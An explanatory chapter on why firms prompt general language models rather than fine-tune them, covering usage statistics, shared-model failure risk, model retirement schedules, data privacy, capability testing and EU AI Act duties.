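Even when labels are cheap, fine-tuning requires someone who knows how to train a model, while prompting requires only someone who can describe the task. This changes who can give a computer a task and which tasks are worth giving it. It also makes many tasks depend on a single model, which usually belongs to another company.

### Tasks that exist only as text

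Suppose the firm's head of support wants to answer angry customers first. Finding angry messages with a fine-tuned classifier would be a new project that needs new labels. With a prompt, the head of support can write "Does this customer sound angry? Answer yes or no", paste in twenty recent messages and read the answers. If the model counts a polite cancellation as angry, one more sentence in the prompt may fix it. The trial takes perhaps half an hour, so the firm loses little time if the idea turns out to be useless.

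A trial like this can show that an idea is workable, but not how accurate the model is. Even if all twenty answers are right, they support a claim of only about 87% accuracy, by the same formula that gave 58 test labels for a 95% claim.

Prompting also makes one-off tasks practical. Suppose the firm recalls a phone charger that went on sale a month ago and needs to find every message since then in which a customer mentioned one getting hot, even if they called it "the plug thing". It will search about 30,000 messages once, which is far too few to justify paying people to label training data for a dedicated model. Prompting one of the cheapest models to do the search costs about a dollar.

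Demand for some tasks peaks for only a few days a year. Anthropic found that on 14 April 2026, just before the US tax deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. They stayed about as common on 15 April and fell sharply the next day. A model trained only for tax questions would be little used for most of the year.

One conversation can also mix tasks. An employee might paste in a complaint written in French, then ask in turn for a translation, a category, a reply in French, and a two-line note for the billing team. Separate models would need extra software to pass the text from one to the next. With a single model, the earlier messages stay in the prompt, so the model can use them to interpret a request like "reply to it".

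The earlier answers stay in the prompt too, and they work as demonstrations. If the employee sorts thirty messages in one conversation, the thirty-first comes after thirty demonstrations whose labels the model wrote itself, including any mistakes. GPT-3 tended to repeat whichever label was most common in its prompt, so a long run of billing messages could have made it more likely to label the next one "billing". For routine sorting, the firm should send each message in a separate request.

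### How many tasks people give one model

The most detailed figures on use come from a provider, Anthropic (2026), which took a random sample of a million conversations with its Claude chatbot from one week in November 2025. It used Claude to match each conversation to a task in O*NET, a US government database of the work each occupation involves. The sample contained more than 3,000 different tasks. The ten most common made up 24% of conversations, and the largest of them, correcting errors in software, made up 6%. The remaining tasks averaged about 0.025% each, or about 250 conversations.

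Anthropic also sampled a million requests from its API, the service through which firms connect their own software to the model. Use there was more concentrated, with 32% of requests in the ten most common tasks. But the sample also included many small office jobs, each a tiny share of the total:

| Use of the API | Share of requests |
|---|---|
| Writing personalised sales emails to businesses | 0.47% |
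| Analysing business emails and drafting replies | 0.28% |
| Building and maintaining invoice-processing systems | 0.24% |
| Sorting emails into set classes | 0.23% |
| Managing calendars and appointments | 0.16% |

The fourth row is essentially the firm's own task. It accounted for about 2,300 of the million requests.

By February 2026 the ten most common tasks made up only 19% of chatbot conversations and 33% of API requests, according to Anthropic's March 2026 report. The chatbot figure had fallen partly because programmers moved to other Anthropic products and students were on holiday. Across all the samples so far, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 49% of occupations. For its June 2026 report, Anthropic sorted conversations by what they produced, into more than 30 categories. Explanations made up 17%, documents and reports 15%, and guidance 11%.

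These figures cover one company's customers, and Claude did the sorting. O*NET lists only occupational tasks, so it poorly describes personal use, which made up 42% of chatbot conversations in February. The broad finding that people use one model for thousands of tasks should hold despite these problems, but the exact shares may be wrong.

Describing a task well seems to be a skill that people can learn. In the March data, people who had used Claude for at least six months had a success rate about 5 percentage points higher than newer users. When Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow task, the gap was about 3 points. Practice may explain only part of the gap, because Claude judged the success and people who find a chatbot useful are more likely to still be using it after six months.

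### How often firms fine-tune

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the University of California, Berkeley, provides independent evidence on what firms do. It covers agents, systems in which a language model carries out a task in several steps, often using other software. The researchers interviewed the teams behind 20 systems that real users relied on and surveyed practitioners who were running 86 more.

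Fourteen of the 20 teams used models without any further training. Five fine-tuned on labelled examples, but three of those did so only for some large clients, and four of the five also used ordinary models. One team, working on scientific discovery, used reinforcement learning. The teams that avoided training said it took a lot of work and they would have to repeat it whenever the underlying model changed. Two said existing models already met their needs.

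In the survey, 52% of systems used prompts under 500 tokens, though a few used more than 10,000. People wrote the prompts in 79% of systems, with help from a language model in more than half of those. Only 9% used a program that searches for better prompts automatically.

The 70% is a rough guide at best, because it comes from only 20 teams and the interviewers found the first of them through their own professional contacts. Microsoft counted "hundreds of customers" for its fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which gives some idea of the scale of fine-tuning on one large platform.

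Systems that rely on prompts can still use more than one model. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues have data on this for 22 surveyed systems, 59% of which combined several models. Some teams sent simple steps to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one, and others added a speech model.

### One fault in many tasks

In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Bommasani and colleagues called the spread of a few models across many uses homogenisation. They argued that any improvement to a shared model reaches every use, and that every use also inherits the model's defects.

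Sharing a model makes failures happen together, even if it doesn't make them more frequent. Suppose the firm has 20 tasks, and each has a 5% chance of a serious fault in any year. With 20 separate models that fail independently, the chance of at least one fault is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%, but the chance that ten or more tasks fail in the same year is about one in a hundred million. If all 20 tasks share one model and a fault in it breaks all of them, every task fails in 5% of years and none fail in the rest. Both arrangements average one failed task a year. The firm's staff could sort messages by hand for one broken task, but probably not for twenty.

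In practice, a fault in a model seldom breaks every task, since a change that hurts sorting may leave translation untouched. But it can affect many firms, and 10 of the 20 teams in the interviews said they used a model from Anthropic or OpenAI. Changing provider doesn't always help, because different models can have the same weakness. On the terrorism database, for example, models from Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek all failed on the "Unknown" category.

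### New versions and withdrawn models

A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, so the provider decides when it changes. Mansuri and colleagues give this as a reason for a hospital to run its own model. A hosted model can behave differently from one release to the next, and providers withdraw versions within months, so the hospital has to revalidate its system repeatedly. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues found the same problem among teams whose prompts and tests had become fitted to one model's behavior, so that a newer model could break a working system. For this reason, one team kept an old model running beside its replacement.

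OpenAI publishes its withdrawal dates. These are some of the models that it was about to shut down in early December 2026:

| Model | Date of the version | Notice given | Shutdown | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20 November 2024 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | GPT-6 Luna |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | GPT-6 Luna |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
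| GPT-5 nano | 7 August 2025 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | GPT-6 Luna |

These versions lasted between 16 and 26 months. OpenAI's policy promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or legal concerns require a faster withdrawal. However, the dates for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are only three months apart. OpenAI can withdraw preview models with as little as two weeks' notice.

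Withdrawals also affect research. GPT-4o sorted the head-scan reports and the German survey answers. GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI will withdraw on the same day, was one of the models that sorted news items and table rows. From mid-January 2027, nobody will be able to repeat those tests with these models through OpenAI's standard service.

When a provider withdraws a model, a firm that uses it for 20 tasks has to test a replacement on all 20 within the same few months. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on both models and compare the outputs, speed and cost before they switch. At 300 labelled messages per task, the comparison uses 6,000 messages. If the firm has kept the labels, this costs a few dollars and takes perhaps a day of someone's time. Otherwise, someone has to label the messages again.

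The firm should also keep its prompts and test sets on its own computers. OpenAI stored customers' reusable prompts and offered tools for testing them, but set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for both.

Fine-tuning a hosted model does not protect customers from its retirement, because OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions together with the model they came from. Its remaining fine-tuning customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027, eight days before OpenAI shuts down GPT-4.1.

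The teams that Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed gave model changes as a reason not to fine-tune, while Mansuri and colleagues gave them as a reason to do it. The difference is who controls the weights. A firm that fine-tunes a downloaded model can keep the same version for as long as it likes. A firm that depends on a provider will have to switch models, and it is easier to adapt a prompt than to fine-tune again. A firm can also prompt a downloaded model without fine-tuning it, which keeps the version fixed and leaves the firm free to change tasks, provided that an open model is accurate enough.

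### Data that leave the organisation

Each request to a hosted model sends the new message to another company, along with everything else in the prompt. Demonstrations are sent again with every request, so if the firm uses a real customer's complaint as a demonstration and sorts 1,000 messages a day, it sends that complaint out 365,000 times a year. The firm can invent the demonstrations instead, or remove names and other identifying details first.

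In the survey, 69% of the systems retrieved confidential data. Some teams, including one that worked with medical records, relied on contracts that forbid the provider to train on their users' data. Three of the 20 teams used open models instead, because rules prevented them from sharing data or because their volume made a hosted model too expensive.

Mansuri and colleagues write that patient information generally can't leave a hospital. They first used software to remove identifying details from every report. A hospital that runs a trained model itself avoids the problem in daily use, but still has to solve it once if a hosted model writes the training labels.

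### Testing a model without a list of its uses

The firm can test its sorter because it knows what the sorter is for. The developer of a general model can't list every task the model will be used for, since anyone can invent a new one by typing a sentence. The developer can test a sample, but people use the model for thousands of tasks, and most will never have been tested individually.

Developers can look at real use instead. When Anthropic had Claude judge its own conversations, it rated 67% of those from the chatbot and 49% of those from the API as successful. The API figure may be lower because each record shows only one request and its response, so users had no chance to correct the model. Success rates were also lower for tasks that would take a person longer. This method covers tasks that nobody thought to test. But a model that misunderstands a task may well misjudge its own answer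 in the same way, and Anthropic treats the measure as a rough guide.

A second difficulty is that a test measures a model and its prompt together. GPT-3 could unscramble few words until its prompt included solved examples, and in 2022, asking a model to think step by step greatly raised its accuracy on arithmetic problems. In both cases, a tester who tried only the first prompt would have wrongly reported that the model lacked the ability.

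If $s(p)$ is the score that a model would get with prompt $p$, its ability can be defined as the best score that any prompt would produce:

$$A = \max_{p} s(p) \;\geq\; \max_{p \,\in\, \text{prompts tried}} s(p)$$

Nobody can try every prompt, so a test gives a lower limit. A high score shows that the ability is there, unless the model had already seen the answers. A low score shows only that the prompts that the tester tried did not bring it out. How much weight the low score deserves depends on how hard the tester tried, so a report of a low score should say what the tester did. At a minimum, the tester should have:

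- read the raw answers, in case the scoring program misread correct ones;
- tried several wordings of the instruction, with and without demonstrations;
- let the model reason before it answered;
- given it any tools that a real user would have, such as the ability to run code.

Testing many prompts and reporting the best score tends to overstate accuracy, because the best score is partly luck. Suppose 20 prompts are equally good and each would get 80% right in the long run. On 250 questions, chance typically moves a score by about 2.5 points, so the best of the 20 would score about 85% if their errors were unrelated. The tester should therefore score the winning prompt again on new questions before reporting a result.

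Fine-tuning is a stronger way to search for a hidden ability, since a model that still fails after training on a task probably can't do it. But a higher score after training doesn't prove that the model already had the ability, because training can also teach it something new. When GPT-4o improved on the German survey answers after fine-tuning, it had mostly learned the researchers' own conventions for leftover answers, which it could hardly have known before.

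Examples in a prompt can also draw a model away from the behaviour its developer intended.

Firms that build on a general model can avoid much of this difficulty by limiting what their system does. Sixteen of the 20 teams fixed the sequence of steps in advance, and 68% of systems in the survey took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Even so, 15 of the 20 teams had no set of test questions with known answers and relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions in live use. Four of the five teams that built a test set assembled it from existing material, such as logs and support tickets. Feedback can also come too late. One team, whose system handled insurance approvals, learned of mistakes only when money was lost or a patient's approval was delayed.

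### General-purpose AI in EU law

The European Union's AI Act has a separate category for models that can do many tasks. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur quotes the definition in Article 3(63) on its page *General-purpose AI models*. A general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", is capable of "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into many other systems. The definition excludes models that exist only for research or prototyping and have not reached the market. It depends on what the model can do, so applying it doesn't require a list of the model's uses. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 99*, large generative models are a typical example. A BERT model fine-tuned to sort messages into four classes would not qualify.

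The Act divides duties between the provider of the model and the firms that use it. AI Tech Connect lists the provider's basic duties as documenting the model, giving information to firms that build on it, having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the model's training content. According to the European Commission, providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate and secure those models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

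The Act changed on 27 July 2026, when an amending law came into force. Steptoe, a law firm, notes that the amendments did not suspend or delay the duties on general-purpose models. They did delay the rules for high-risk systems, which are systems with uses that the Act considers especially sensitive. *Digital Omnibus on AI* and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* give the dates now in force:

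| Who | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Documentation, information for other firms, copyright policy, summary of training content | 2 August 2025, with enforcement by the Commission from 2 August 2026 |
| Providers and deployers of any AI system | Take measures to support staff's understanding of AI | 2 February 2025, in a milder form since 27 July 2026 |
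| Providers and deployers of certain systems | Transparency, such as marking synthetic content | Mostly 2 August 2026 |
| Providers and deployers of high-risk systems in areas such as employment and education | Rules for high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Providers and deployers of high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | Rules for high-risk systems | 2 August 2028 |

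A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. Under the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, a firm that builds a product on someone else's model and sells it is a provider of a system rather than a model.

The firm's main duty when using its message sorter is probably to support its staff's understanding. The Act used to require a sufficient level of understanding, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that this did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones. The duty covers everyone who operates the system for the firm, which would include the head of support who writes a prompt about angry customers.

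The rules for high-risk systems depend on what a system is for, and changing one sentence of a prompt can change that. If someone at the firm rewrites the prompt so that the system sorts job applications into "interview" and "reject" instead of sorting messages, the new use would probably be high-risk, because employment is one of the sensitive areas. The firm would then face a much longer list of duties from December 2027, even though the model and the software would be the same.

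Two bans that have applied since 2 December 2026 cover systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. A provider breaks the law if its system is meant for this, or if such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and it has not taken reasonable measures to prevent it. A deployer breaks the law only by using a system for that purpose. Providers of general systems therefore have to consider uses well beyond the ones they advertise, though the law doesn't expect them to foresee everything.
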